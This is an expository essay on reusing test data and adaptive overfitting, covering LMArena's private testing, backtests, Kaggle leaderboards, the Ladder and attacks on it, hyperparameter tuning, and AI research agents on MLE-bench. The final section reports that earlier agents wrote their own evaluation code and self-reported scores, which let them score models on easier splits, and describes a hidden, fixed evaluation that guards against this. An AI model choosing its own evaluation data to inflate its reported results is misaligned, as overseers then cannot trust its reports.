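LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of this lead depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen that difference arbitrarily. The operators estimate that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' formula for identical versions gives 18 points in that case, so the two sides' estimates of the gain from luck are much closer than their headline figures suggest.

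Most of the disagreement is about whether to count real differences between versions as inflation. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of 6.3 points. If the best of 20 versions scores 50 points above their average, the combined standard deviation √(τ² + σ²) must be about 27. By the formula for luck, about 3 of those points are luck, and the other 47 reflect Arena voters' real preference for that version. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

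The operators are right that most of such a lead would be genuine, but the comparison is still unfair. A company that submits 27 versions can find out from the votes which one people like, while a company that submits one has to guess. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, the weaker of two families of models came out ahead because its provider could choose among several versions. LMArena replies that any provider may submit as many versions as it likes, within the site's capacity, and that it published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024.

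Voters' preferences also differ from general quality. In April 2025, the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference, according to a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2025). They then added the publicly available version to the site. The operators later defended their policy by saying that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that the company can choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

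Private testing gives a company data as well as scores, because it can collect the prompts that users send to its models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objects that this does not show what would happen on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model. Either way, training on questions similar to those in the test is closer to contamination than to adaptive reuse.

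The error that luck adds to a model's score should shrink over time on this leaderboard, because new votes arrive after the release and nobody used them to choose the model. If the first 3,000 votes made the score 11 points too high, pooling them with 3,000 new ones would roughly halve the error. But a company can announce its model's rank on release day, before the new votes come in.

Arena's operators have since addressed this in the site's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). As of April 2026, they mark the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. The rules do not set a number. If a company wants a score at launch, it must also confirm in writing that the model it tested early is the one it will release.

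Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private score permanently and limiting how many versions each company could test at once. They suggested a limit of three. Arena still allows multiple versions and shares their results only with the company. The preliminary label deals with the part of a winner's lead that comes from luck, but companies that test more versions still have the advantage of choosing from more of them.

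### Backtests and short records

Investment analysts often lack fresh data. They backtest a trading rule by calculating how it would have performed on past prices. Once they have tried many rules on the same few years, they can't collect another sample of those years, and waiting for new data is slow.

A common score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average annual return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of annual returns. For a worthless rule, the true ratio is 0, but the ratio measured over y years has a standard error of about 1/√y. Using daily instead of monthly prices barely reduces this error, because the error depends on how many years the record covers.

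Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, work out how long a backtest must be after N trials. The best of N independent worthless rules has an expected Sharpe ratio of m/√y. Setting this equal to a target ratio S and solving for y gives the minimum backtest length:

y = (m/S)² < 2·ln N/S².

Suppose an analyst tries 45 rules and presents the best, which has a Sharpe ratio of 1. A standard approximation gives m = 2.24 for 45 trials, so y = 2.24² = 5.0 years. This means that the best of 45 worthless rules is expected to reach a ratio of 1 by luck on a five-year record. With 400 trials, the same is expected on a record of 8.8 years.

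Even the minimum of five years is not a safe length, because luck alone would be expected to produce a result as good as the analyst's. Steve LeCompte, who summarises research for investors, overstates the risk when he writes that 45 trials on five years of data "almost guarantee" a ratio of 1. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one worthless rule reaches that ratio is about 43 percent.

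Overfitting can leave an investor who buys the winning rule with an expected loss on new data, rather than just no extra gain. This happens when past prices influence later ones, which Bailey and colleagues call memory effects. The formula would help investors discount a backtest, but they need to know N, the number of configurations tried, and analysts rarely report it.

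## Can a test set be reused safely?

The simplest protection is to keep a test set hidden, score one finished model on it and never use it again. The score is unbiased because nobody could have used earlier results on that set to tune the model. But this takes a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 items. To measure every change that precisely, the student with the fifty changes would need fifty such sets, or over 900,000 photographs. If she divided 50,000 photographs into fifty sets of 1,000, each score would have a margin of error of 4.3 points, too wide to show whether most of her changes helped.

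### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle reuses the public part of each test set and keeps the private part hidden until the competition ends. Because the private labels weren't used to choose the final submissions, the bound for fixed models applies to all of them at once. With 200 final submissions and 8,400 private items, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every submission's private accuracy is within 2.3 percentage points of its true accuracy.

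Competitions vary in how much of the test set they use for the public leaderboard. *Analysis of the Human Protein Atlas Image Classification competition* reports that the contest used 29 percent for the leaderboard and 71 percent for the final evaluation. *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* describes a 2022 challenge that used 13 percent for the leaderboard and the rest for the final evaluation. Teams could submit up to 20 sets of predictions a week for the six weeks the leaderboard was open. A smaller public portion leaves more data for the final ranking, but it makes leaderboard scores noisier and easier to overfit.

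The split does not make the public ranking more reliable, so Kaggle also limits how often a team may submit. The private part works only once, because after the organisers publish the final ranking, anyone who builds on the winning model is using the private scores to choose what to try next.

Some datasets are too small to split. *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis* describes a challenge on predicting outcomes for leukaemia patients, with a test set of only 100 people. The organisers used all 100 for the final evaluation and a different random subset of about 75 for each week's leaderboard. This added some noise to the weekly scores. If the score were plain accuracy at 75 percent, leaving out a random quarter of the patients would typically move it by 2.5 points. But each patient still counted in about three weeks out of four, so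 information about the whole test set leaked over time. The limit of one submission a week for twelve weeks probably protected the test set more than the changing subsets did.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose putting a program between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can do whatever she likes with the training data, but she can question the holdout only through the program, which they call Thresholdout. Each question asks for an average of numbers between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy. The program then takes these steps:

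1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It adds random noise to a fixed threshold T and checks whether the two averages differ by more than the result.
3. If they don't, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise and deducts one from a budget B.
5. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

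Suppose T is 4 points. If the student's model scores 84 percent on the training photographs and 82 percent on the holdout, the program will usually return 84. If the scores are 97 and 81 percent, it might return 80.3 and deduct one unit from her budget. She uses up budget when her model has overfitted the training data, because only then does she need a correction.

Modern neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so nearly every question about their accuracy would use up some of the budget. The student could avoid this by keeping an open validation set and having the program compare the holdout with that set instead of the training data. The guarantee still holds because it only requires both sets to be random samples from the same source. She would then use up budget only after overfitting the validation set.

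### Why privacy limits overfitting

The noise makes Thresholdout's answers differentially private. Computer scientists developed differential privacy to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. A randomised procedure is differentially private if replacing one item in the data changes the probability of any possible output by at most a factor of e^c, where c is a small number.

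This limits overfitting because the answers the student gets hardly depend on any single photograph. If one holdout photograph were swapped with a fresh one from the same source before she began, she would end up with each possible model about as often as before. Her final model therefore can't be right much more often on the holdout photograph than on the fresh one. Its expected accuracy on the holdout is at most e^c times its expected accuracy on new data. If c is 0.05, the holdout score is on average at most about 5 percent too high (4 points for a model that is truly 80 percent accurate).

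Replacing one item in a holdout of 10,000 changes the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, so noise of one or two points easily hides the change. At the noise level in Dwork and colleagues' example, each answer that uses budget adds 0.01 to c, so five add 0.05. Answers that only confirm agreement add nothing further.

The privacy losses add up in this way even when the analyst uses one answer to choose her next question. Hardt gives this property as the reason differential privacy suits adaptive analysis, since other measures of stability can fail when an analyst runs several stable procedures in sequence. He adds that the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size.

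Dwork and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50 percent. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, took the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and let them vote on each label. On an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier scored over 63 percent on average across 100 runs. When the analyst could use the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy, because T was 4 points.

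In another test, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, enough for an ideal classifier to reach about 61 percent accuracy. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the protection did not hide the signal.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. For each answer, Dwork and colleagues prove that

Pr(error > T + (t + 1)·w) ≤ 6·exp(−w²n) + exp(−t/8),

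where w sets the noise level, t is any positive number and the budget is w²n. With the experiment's values, w = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the first term on the right is 2.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the formula guarantees nothing. To get each answer within 5 points with 95 percent confidence, the holdout would need about 1.8 million examples, and the budget would then be six. A second formula lets the budget grow with n², but it contains a factor of 1/1,400 and becomes the better of the two only for far larger holdouts. Dwork and colleagues say that they did not intend the proof's values for direct use. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem that the method works at ordinary sizes, but it covers only one kind of analyst.

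### The Ladder

Competition organisers can't easily use Thresholdout, because it requires them to keep the whole holdout set secret, and contestants normally receive the test items without the labels. Blum and Hardt noticed that a leaderboard only needs to report the accuracy of the best submission so far, which is easier than reporting the accuracy of every submission.

Their Ladder has a step size η. If âₜ is the measured accuracy of submission t and Rₜ is the score on display, then

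Rₜ = âₜ rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if âₜ > Rₜ₋₁ + η

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the step is one point and the displayed score is 81 percent. A submission that scores 81.7 percent doesn't change the displayed score, but one that scores 82.3 percent raises it to 82. If the displayed score doesn't change, the contestant can't tell whether her submission was slightly better than her best or much worse.

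The proof of the Ladder's guarantee counts how many different histories a contestant could see. The displayed score lies between 0 and 1 and rises by about η or more each time, so it can rise only about 1/η times. To describe a whole history, it is enough to list the rounds in which the score rose and the new values, because the display stayed the same in every other round. Blum and Hardt show that this takes at most

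b = (1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η)

bits for k submissions. The tree of possible submissions therefore has at most 2ᵇ branches, and the union bound gives a margin of about √(b/n). The rounding adds an error of up to η. A smaller step reduces the rounding error but allows more histories, and the two errors balance when η is about

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The total error is then of the same order, and k appears in it only inside a logarithm. On a standard leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with √k.

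On a small test set, even this guarantee is loose. With 4,000 labels and the best choice of η, the proof limits the error after 400 submissions to about 21 points, which is no better than the 18.7-point margin for an analyst who learns only whether each of her 400 classifiers scored above half. The Ladder does improve the bound for a million submissions, to about 26 points from more than 100 without it.

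The Ladder did much better than its guarantee in the simulation where the standard leaderboard failed. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step, accepting a new score only if the gain is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. The student's gain of one photograph would not count, because its standard error is three.

They also adapted the attack to the Ladder by using only the classifiers that had improved the displayed score in the vote. The vote's bias was no larger than the best of k random classifiers would show by chance. The attacker ran out of useful feedback because each new record makes the next one harder to reach. In a random sequence of 400 scores, only six or seven are expected to set a record, even if no minimum margin is required. On the standard leaderboard, about 200 classifiers could be used in the vote.

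To check whether the Ladder would distort the rankings of honest contestants, Blum and Hardt used it to replay 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was very close to Kaggle's, with only a few swaps in the top ten, none of them statistically significant. But a replay can't show how contestants would have worked with less feedback from the leaderboard.

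Blum and Hardt also suggest that the Ladder may explain why overfitting is often mild on unprotected benchmarks. An analyst who ignores every result not well above her previous best learns no more than she would from the Ladder. A student who keeps every change that classifies one more photograph correctly does not have this protection.

### Ways around the Ladder

The guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* extends the proof to M accounts and finds an error of order (M·log k/n)^(1/3), so eight accounts double the bound. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, rounded to the step size, so the Ladder protects little better than a standard leaderboard. Blum and Hardt offer a stricter version that runs one Ladder per rank instead of one per team and does not need the one-account rule.

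Exact ranks leak information too, even if the scores are hidden. The same paper describes an attacker who submits almost identical answers from two accounts. If changing one answer moves one account above the other, she learns that the change was correct. She can then repeat the process, starting from the higher-ranked answers, until every label is right. A safe leaderboard therefore has to show some unequal models as tied.

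The version of the Ladder that sets its own step has a further weakness. An attacker submits a list with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, then repeatedly swaps a 0 with a 1. If both swapped answers were wrong, she gets two more items right. The standard error for two differing items is √2, or about 1.4 items, so the leaderboard accepts the improvement and confirms both labels. Changing one answer at a time would not work, because the one-item gain would equal the standard error, and the leaderboard accepts only gains that exceed it.

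Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that the Ladder can fail badly on small datasets. In their attack, a contestant submits one regression for each measurement and notes which submission caused the last rise in the displayed score. She keeps that measurement, tries adding each of the others, and repeats. They simulated 120 cases, split into three sets of about 40, with 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome. After ten rounds and almost 10,000 submissions, the public error had fallen to about 0.4, although the expected error on new data was about 1.

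A proposed variant, LadderBoot, hides small differences by adding noise to the displayed score. It draws random samples from the test items, with replacement, and reports the average score over those samples. Averaging ten samples left enough noise to hide which submission had caused the last rise, but averaging 100 or 1,000 did not. A contestant can still remove the noise by submitting the same model many times and averaging the scores, so organisers also have to reject duplicates or limit submissions.

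Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, attacks the original Ladder by making it keep displaying new scores. Suppose an attacker is certain of the labels of some easy items. She first answers many of them wrongly, then corrects a few more in each submission until the displayed score rises. Since she knows how much the easy items contributed, she can work out how well her random guesses did on the others. She can do this about 1/η times before the score can rise no further, and a majority vote over that many guesses gains about √(1/(ηn)).

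This attack explains the cube root in the Ladder's error. A smaller step gives the attacker more answers, while a larger one makes the displayed scores less precise, and the two effects balance at η = n^(−1/3). Hardt proves that no leaderboard that reports nearly exact scores whenever it responds can do better in the worst case, and he includes both versions of the Ladder in this group.

His own remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to the comparison and to the displayed score. It reduces the error from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million test items, and ignoring constants too, the error falls from 1 percentage point to 0.4. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n largely defeated the attack. That much noise is 1.3 points on 50,000 items but 4.7 points on 4,000, where it would hide most of the differences that contestants care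 about.

### The limits of any method

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can give valid answers to more than about n³ adaptive questions about n data points. The proof assumes, as is standard, that certain problems are hard for computers. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n², which nearly matches what the best efficient methods achieve. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, an efficient method can answer exponentially many.

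For a test set of 10,000 items, n² is 100 million, far more questions than a research group could ask by hand. The barrier also concerns the worst possible analyst and data. Slower methods can answer more questions in principle, but Steinke and Ullman prove that a similar limit holds, regardless of computing power, when each data point has many more attributes than there are data points. Thresholdout and the Ladder avoid the barrier by not giving a precise answer to every question.

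For most competitions, the number of test items is a more pressing limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* estimates that the Ladder needs about a million items to keep its error within 0.01, or one percentage point. This estimate uses only the cube root in the paper's bound (1/0.01³ is a million) and leaves out the constants and logarithms. With them, the bound requires about 14 million items for 400 submissions from one account. If all 400 models were fixed in advance, 48,400 items would be enough for the same margin.

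Few competitions have a million labelled examples to spare, and the paper asks whether contestants would gain more from training on them. This is a strong objection to relying on the guarantee, but a weaker one to using the Ladder, which performed much better in simulation than its worst-case bound. The paper left open whether the cube root was the true rate or only a limit of the proof. Hardt later used an attack to show that it is the true rate in the worst case.

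Another limit is that many benchmarks have no single best model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* proposes a Frontier Ladder for benchmarks that score models on several criteria and tests it on collections of tasks for language models.

### What organisers use

Organisers have rarely adopted these methods. *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors* describes one exception, a challenge on predicting how strongly drug compounds bind to a family of enzymes. The organisers used a modified LadderBoot in an intermediate round and allowed one submission a day for 60 days. In the main rounds, they simply capped submissions at three in one round and two in the other. Chaibub Neto and colleagues had planned to use their method in this series of challenges, and hoped it would let organisers who allowed three submissions safely allow 30 or 300.

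A cap on submissions is easier to explain and enforce. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* reports a limit of five per team in a contest to predict premature births. The organisers ran the teams' programs on the test data themselves, so contestants could not inspect the test items or label them by hand. Teams were ranked by their best result. If a team's five models were equally good and their errors independent, taking the best result would raise the team's score by about 1.2 standard errors.

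Most organisers also have little reason to use more elaborate protection. Roelofs and colleagues found hardly any overfitting in Kaggle competitions with large, properly divided test sets, and contestants want to see each attempt's score. Protection is most useful on small test sets, but there, noise strong enough to stop an attacker can also hide a real improvement.

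## What changes when software does the searching?

The student could have used a tuning program to make her fifty changes. She would list the hyperparameters and the values each may take. The program would train a model with one configuration after another, score each model on held-out data and return the best. Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter. Random search draws configurations at random from ranges a person has chosen. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next configuration.

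| | Student | Tuning program |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the next attempt | Experience and hunches, including ideas she had not planned to try | A fixed rule, within a search space that a person wrote down |
| Feedback | Scores, and anything else she looks at, such as the misclassified photographs | Usually one validation score per attempt |
| Memory | Patchy, though the changes she kept remain in the model | All earlier scores in Bayesian optimisation; only the best so far in grid and random search |
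| Stopping | When she is satisfied or the deadline arrives | Usually after a set number of attempts |
| Record | Whatever she wrote down | Configuration, random seed and score of every attempt |

Grid and random search are not adaptive, because no score influences which configuration comes next. If the program trains every model on separate data, the bound for fixed models applies, and the margin for 500 random configurations and 1,000 validation photographs is 7.0 points. The student's fifty decisions to keep or undo a change give a margin of 14 points, so a program can make ten times as many attempts as a person and still have a tighter guarantee. Bayesian optimisation loses this advantage because it uses earlier scores to choose the next configuration.

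### Selection by hand and by program

In his draft book *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, Burfoot (2011) argues that it makes no statistical difference whether a person or an algorithm selects the hypothesis. He calls the human version "manual overfitting" and illustrates it with a story about a bank analyst.

Thomas wants to use 1,000 economic indicators to predict whether the yen-dollar exchange rate will rise the next day. He writes down a large family of simple rules, and his program finds one that is right on all 500 days in his data. A theorem based on the union bound implies that such a rule will probably work on new days too, provided the family is small enough. His boss demands a stronger guarantee. Thomas tries other families, most of which fail, until he finds a smaller one that also contains a rule that is right on all 500 days, so the theorem now appears to give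 him a better guarantee.

Then he notices that the new rule is almost identical to the old one. He could have taken his first family, thrown out 90 percent of the rules while keeping the successful one, and claimed a tenth of the original risk. The theorem requires him to choose the family before he sees the data. By trying one family after another, he did part of the program's work by hand and selected from a much larger class than he admitted. (Burfoot's numbers are also off, since the theorem would require about 4,000 days of data for the first family, but the argument doesn't depend on them.)

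The size of the fault depends on what Thomas would have been willing to try. If he had listed 1,000 families of equal size in advance, the union bound would have to cover 1,000 times as many rules. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so about 700 more days would make up for that. But Thomas invented his families as he went along, so nobody can say how many he might have tried. A program working through a written list does not have this problem.

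Burfoot applies the same argument to research communities, which use benchmarks to select among published methods. He also claims that the programmer's usual cycle of writing, testing and fixing code "just does not work" in machine learning unless new data arrive each time. That claim is too strong, because the results on ImageNet and Kaggle show that the cycle can work well when the test set is large.

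### How a program overfits validation data

A tuning program can overfit without any human help. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, trace this to the variance of the score that guides the search. Let G be the true error of a configuration and g the error measured on a limited sample. Then

E[(g − G)²] = (E[g] − G)² + E[(g − E[g])²].

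The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Bias may do no harm in a search. If the measured error were five points too high for every configuration, the program would still pick the right one. Variance does more damage, because it lets a configuration score best by chance on this sample.

Cawley and Talbot generated points from four overlapping clouds, two for each class, so that they could calculate a model's true error. They drew 1,000 samples of only 64 points each. For each sample, a program adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to lower the error in four-fold cross-validation. On average, the cross-validated error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

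They found the same problem in real data. Their classifier judges a new case by its similarity to the training cases. In the simple version, one hyperparameter controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The flexible version has a separate one for each input, so the program can give more weight to the informative inputs. Setting them all equal gives the simple version, so the best flexible configuration can't be worse than the best simple one.

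Yet the flexible version had significantly higher test error on most of the 13 datasets and significantly lower error on only one. On a dataset called "heart", with 13 inputs and 170 training cases, test error rose from 16.7 to 22.8 percent, even though the flexible version scored better on the measure the program was optimising. The one significant improvement was on a dataset with 1,300 training cases, where test error fell from 3.0 to 2.2 percent. More hyperparameters give the program more ways to fit chance variation in the sample, which is larger in small samples.

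### Nested cross-validation

This kind of overfitting also distorts the reported result if researchers tune and evaluate on the same data. Cawley and Talbot describe a harmless-looking habit in which a researcher chooses the hyperparameters in a "preliminary study" of all the data, often by hand, then fixes them and runs cross-validation. Each model trains without its test cases, but the researcher has already used those cases to choose the hyperparameters.

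Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole search inside each round of testing:

1. Divide the data into, say, ten parts and set one aside.
2. Run the complete search on the other nine, using a separate cross-validation within them to compare configurations.
3. Train a model with the winning configuration on those nine parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the ten parts and average the ten scores.

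The average estimates how well the whole procedure of searching and training works, not how well any one configuration does, because the ten searches may choose different ones. A search can still pick a poor configuration, but the average includes the resulting drop in performance.

When Cawley and Talbot compared the two procedures, using a program that tuned only two hyperparameters, the preliminary study made the error look lower on all 13 datasets. The median difference was only 0.2 percentage points, but the largest was 1.2, on breast cancer data where three competing classifiers had differed by just 0.2 points in a fair comparison. Some of the difference may be a real benefit of tuning on all the data instead of nine tenths of it, so these figures are probably upper limits on the leak.

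The main drawback is computing time. With 500 configurations and five inner parts, a single search takes 2,500 training runs, so ten outer rounds take 25,000. A manual search is impractical to repeat this way, because the student would have to redo her month of work ten times, each time forgetting everything she had learned. A program can start each round without keeping any information from the data it has already processed.

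### How often tuning backfires

A search can also lose a good configuration after finding it. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measure how often this happens. They call the configuration with the best validation score so far the incumbent. Overtuning is the difference in true error between the current incumbent and the best incumbent so far:

overtuning = error of current incumbent − lowest error of any incumbent so far.

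Suppose the default configuration has a validation error of 20 percent and a true error of 21 percent. The program then finds a second configuration with errors of 18 and 19 percent, and a third with 16 and 20 percent. It returns the third, which has the lowest validation error but a true error one point higher than the second's, so overtuning is one point. The validation-test gap is four points, but a gap alone doesn't mean the program chose badly. If the three true errors had been 24, 22 and 20 percent, the final gap would be the same, but the program would have returned the best configuration.

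To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest true improvement over the default that any incumbent achieved. In the example, this is 1/(21 − 19) = 0.5, so the program lost half of what it had gained. A value above 1 means that tuning ended with a model worse than the default.

A reanalysis of seven published collections of tuning runs, all of which used random search or a grid, found no overtuning in about 60 percent of runs. In about 10 percent, the final configuration was worse than the default or the first one tried. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected over half the runs.

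These percentages leave out the 38.5 percent of runs in which no incumbent beat the default by at least 0.001 (on a scale where, for example, perfect accuracy is 1), because dividing by such a small improvement gives unstable results. The 10 percent that ended worse than the default make up about 6 percent of all runs. The true share is probably higher, because the omitted runs include those in which nothing beat the default, and some of these must have ended below it if the program moved on to another configuration. Many of these additional losses may be tiny, though.

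To find out what reduces overtuning, Schneider and colleagues examined one collection in more detail. It contained 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on samples of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 rows. Two changes helped most consistently:

- Having 5,000 rows instead of 500 reduced the odds of any overtuning by 47 percent.
- Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using a single validation set, reduced the odds by 38 percent.

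Both remedies also made overtuning less severe when it occurred. Longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, but the effect levelled off. The learning method mattered more than either remedy. The odds of overtuning were five times as high with CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as with the elastic net, a simple linear method.

Other remedies gave mixed results. Stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because it can also keep the program from finding a better configuration. Drawing a new validation split for each configuration slightly increased overtuning overall, but reduced it when researchers used a single validation set and scored models by AUC. An earlier study found that setting aside extra data to choose the final configuration made models worse, because less data remained for the search.

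Although Bayesian optimisation uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, it was only slightly more likely to overtune than random search, and its losses were smaller. Schneider and colleagues suggest that its surrogate model may smooth out some of the noise in the scores. They also cite a study of 64 datasets in which Bayesian optimisation's validation scores overstated test performance by more than random search's did, but its final test results were slightly better.

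### The researcher chooses the search space

A tuning program searches only the range of settings that someone chooses for it. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that this choice can determine which of two methods appears better.

Their main example is about optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. An influential study by Wilson and colleagues concluded that two simple optimisers, SGD and Heavy Ball, produce better models than Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Cooper and colleagues repeated one of its experiments, training the image network VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They tuned the learning rate over a grid and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. Adam again had the lowest test accuracy.

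Then they also tuned a hyperparameter of Adam called ε. Adam changes each parameter by

α·m/(√v + ε),

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Usually ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and √v gives each parameter its own step size. But if ε is enormous, such as 10¹², √v hardly matters. The step is then close to (α/ε)·m for every parameter, which is essentially Heavy Ball with a learning rate of α/ε. With this larger search space, all three optimisers performed about equally well.

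Cooper and colleagues picked the configurations with the highest test accuracy, so Adam's larger grid also gave it more chances to score well by luck. But luck isn't needed to explain the result, because Adam can behave like Heavy Ball. A defender of the original conclusion could reply that Adam with such a huge ε shouldn't count as Adam. The researchers partly agree, noting that a narrower claim about Adam with small ε might have held up.

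An appendix to *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* gives an example without this complication. The researchers trained a small language model with Heavy Ball and with a related optimiser, Nesterov, tuning only the learning rate. Nesterov did better when they searched a grid of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball did better when they searched only 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first grid includes every value in the second, so Nesterov probably did best at a learning rate that the second grid skipped. Each comparison used ten runs per optimiser, but more runs on the same grid would not have revealed the problem.

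A larger search space is not always fairer. A larger space helped Adam on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, but the flexible classifier lost accuracy when the program had many hyperparameters to tune on a few hundred cases. Researchers need a space wide enough to include each method's good configurations, and enough data to recognise them. Cooper and colleagues recommend that researchers widen the ranges until performance starts to get worse, and explain in the paper how they chose them.

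They also propose a stricter way to draw conclusions from random search, in which the researcher divides the trials into groups and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. In a test with 200 trials per optimiser, they used a looser version that drew small random groups 10,000 times and counted how often each conclusion held. The claim that SGD beats Adam failed in 79 percent of the draws. That was enough to reject the claim at a threshold of 75 percent, but the result was inconclusive at 80 percent. The mathematical guarantee covers only search ranges that are fairly similar, so it would not protect a reader if the researcher never thought of tuning ε.

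### Logged trials and unrecorded alternatives

Software makes a search easier to check, because the log records how many configurations the program tried, and anyone with the code and data can rerun the search. But software also runs more trials, which matters most when the validation set is small.

The student knows something about photographs, so she can skip thousands of configurations that a random search would waste time on. But even a careful record of her fifty changes would not list the ones she would have tried if the scores had come out differently.

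Most researchers combine manual and automated search. They run a program, look at the results, change the ranges it searches and run it again. Each run has a complete log, but the sequence of runs is still grad student descent, where each step is a whole search instead of a single change. If a student runs five searches of 500 configurations each and publishes only the last log, her readers will see 500 trials but not the other 2,000, or the four times she used the results to decide where to search next.

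## Do AI research agents overfit the data that scores them?

A tuning program picks from settings that a person has listed. An AI research agent can rewrite the training code, so, like the student, it can try ideas that nobody planned. It can also run hundreds of experiments.

Bertran and colleagues used a typical loop. Their agent starts with a description of the task and a working training script, then repeats these steps:

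1. It thinks of a change and edits the script.
2. It trains a model and requests a validation result.
3. It writes down the result and its reasoning.
4. It keeps the change if the result improved, and otherwise restores the earlier version.

The last step is the same rule the student uses to decide which changes to keep. Other agents keep several versions of the code at once, as branches of a tree or as a population whose members they modify and combine. All of these agents choose each change after seeing earlier scores, so they reuse the scoring data adaptively.

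### Missed medals on MLE-bench

MLE-bench consists of 75 Kaggle competitions. An agent earns a medal if its final entry would have placed high enough on the competition's leaderboard. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) compared several ways for an agent to choose which version of its code to modify next. On a smaller version of the benchmark, their best agent won a medal in 47.7 percent of runs, up from 39.6 percent.

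They also looked at how agents choose their final entry. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, reports that choosing it by test score instead of validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. A contestant could not do this, because the test scores are secret until the end, but the experiment shows how often agents picked the wrong entry when they relied on the validation score.

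The gap measures overfitting only indirectly. Suppose an agent has ten models, each with a true accuracy of 81 percent, and scores them all on 1,000 fresh validation items and 1,000 fresh test items. On average, the highest of the ten test scores will be 82.9 percent, while the model with the highest validation score will get 81 percent on the test. Choosing by test score will therefore look better than choosing by validation score, even though no model has overfitted. On the other hand, the comparison covers only the final choice, so it misses any harm done earlier, when a misleading score led the agent to build on a poor version.

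### Noise or fitting?

In many earlier systems, agents split the data, wrote the evaluation code and reported their own scores. An agent could score one model on an easy split and the next on a hard one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also saw bugs that produced a perfect validation score, which no later version could beat.

The researchers split the labelled data once, before their new agent, AIRA2, begins its search. They use 80 percent for training, 10 percent for scoring candidates during the search and 10 percent for choosing the final entry. A separate program scores every candidate, and the agent sees only the search score, not the labels used to compute it.

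They tested AIRA2 on 30 of the competitions, with three runs of up to 72 hours each. The table shows its average percentile rank on the Kaggle leaderboards with and without the new evaluation. First place is 100, and the standard errors are about 4 points.

| Hours of search | With hidden, fixed evaluation | With agents scoring themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
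| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

In the paper's text, the gains are slightly smaller, at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. With a newer language model, AIRA2 reached 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72. The best competing agent reached 72.7 after 24 hours.

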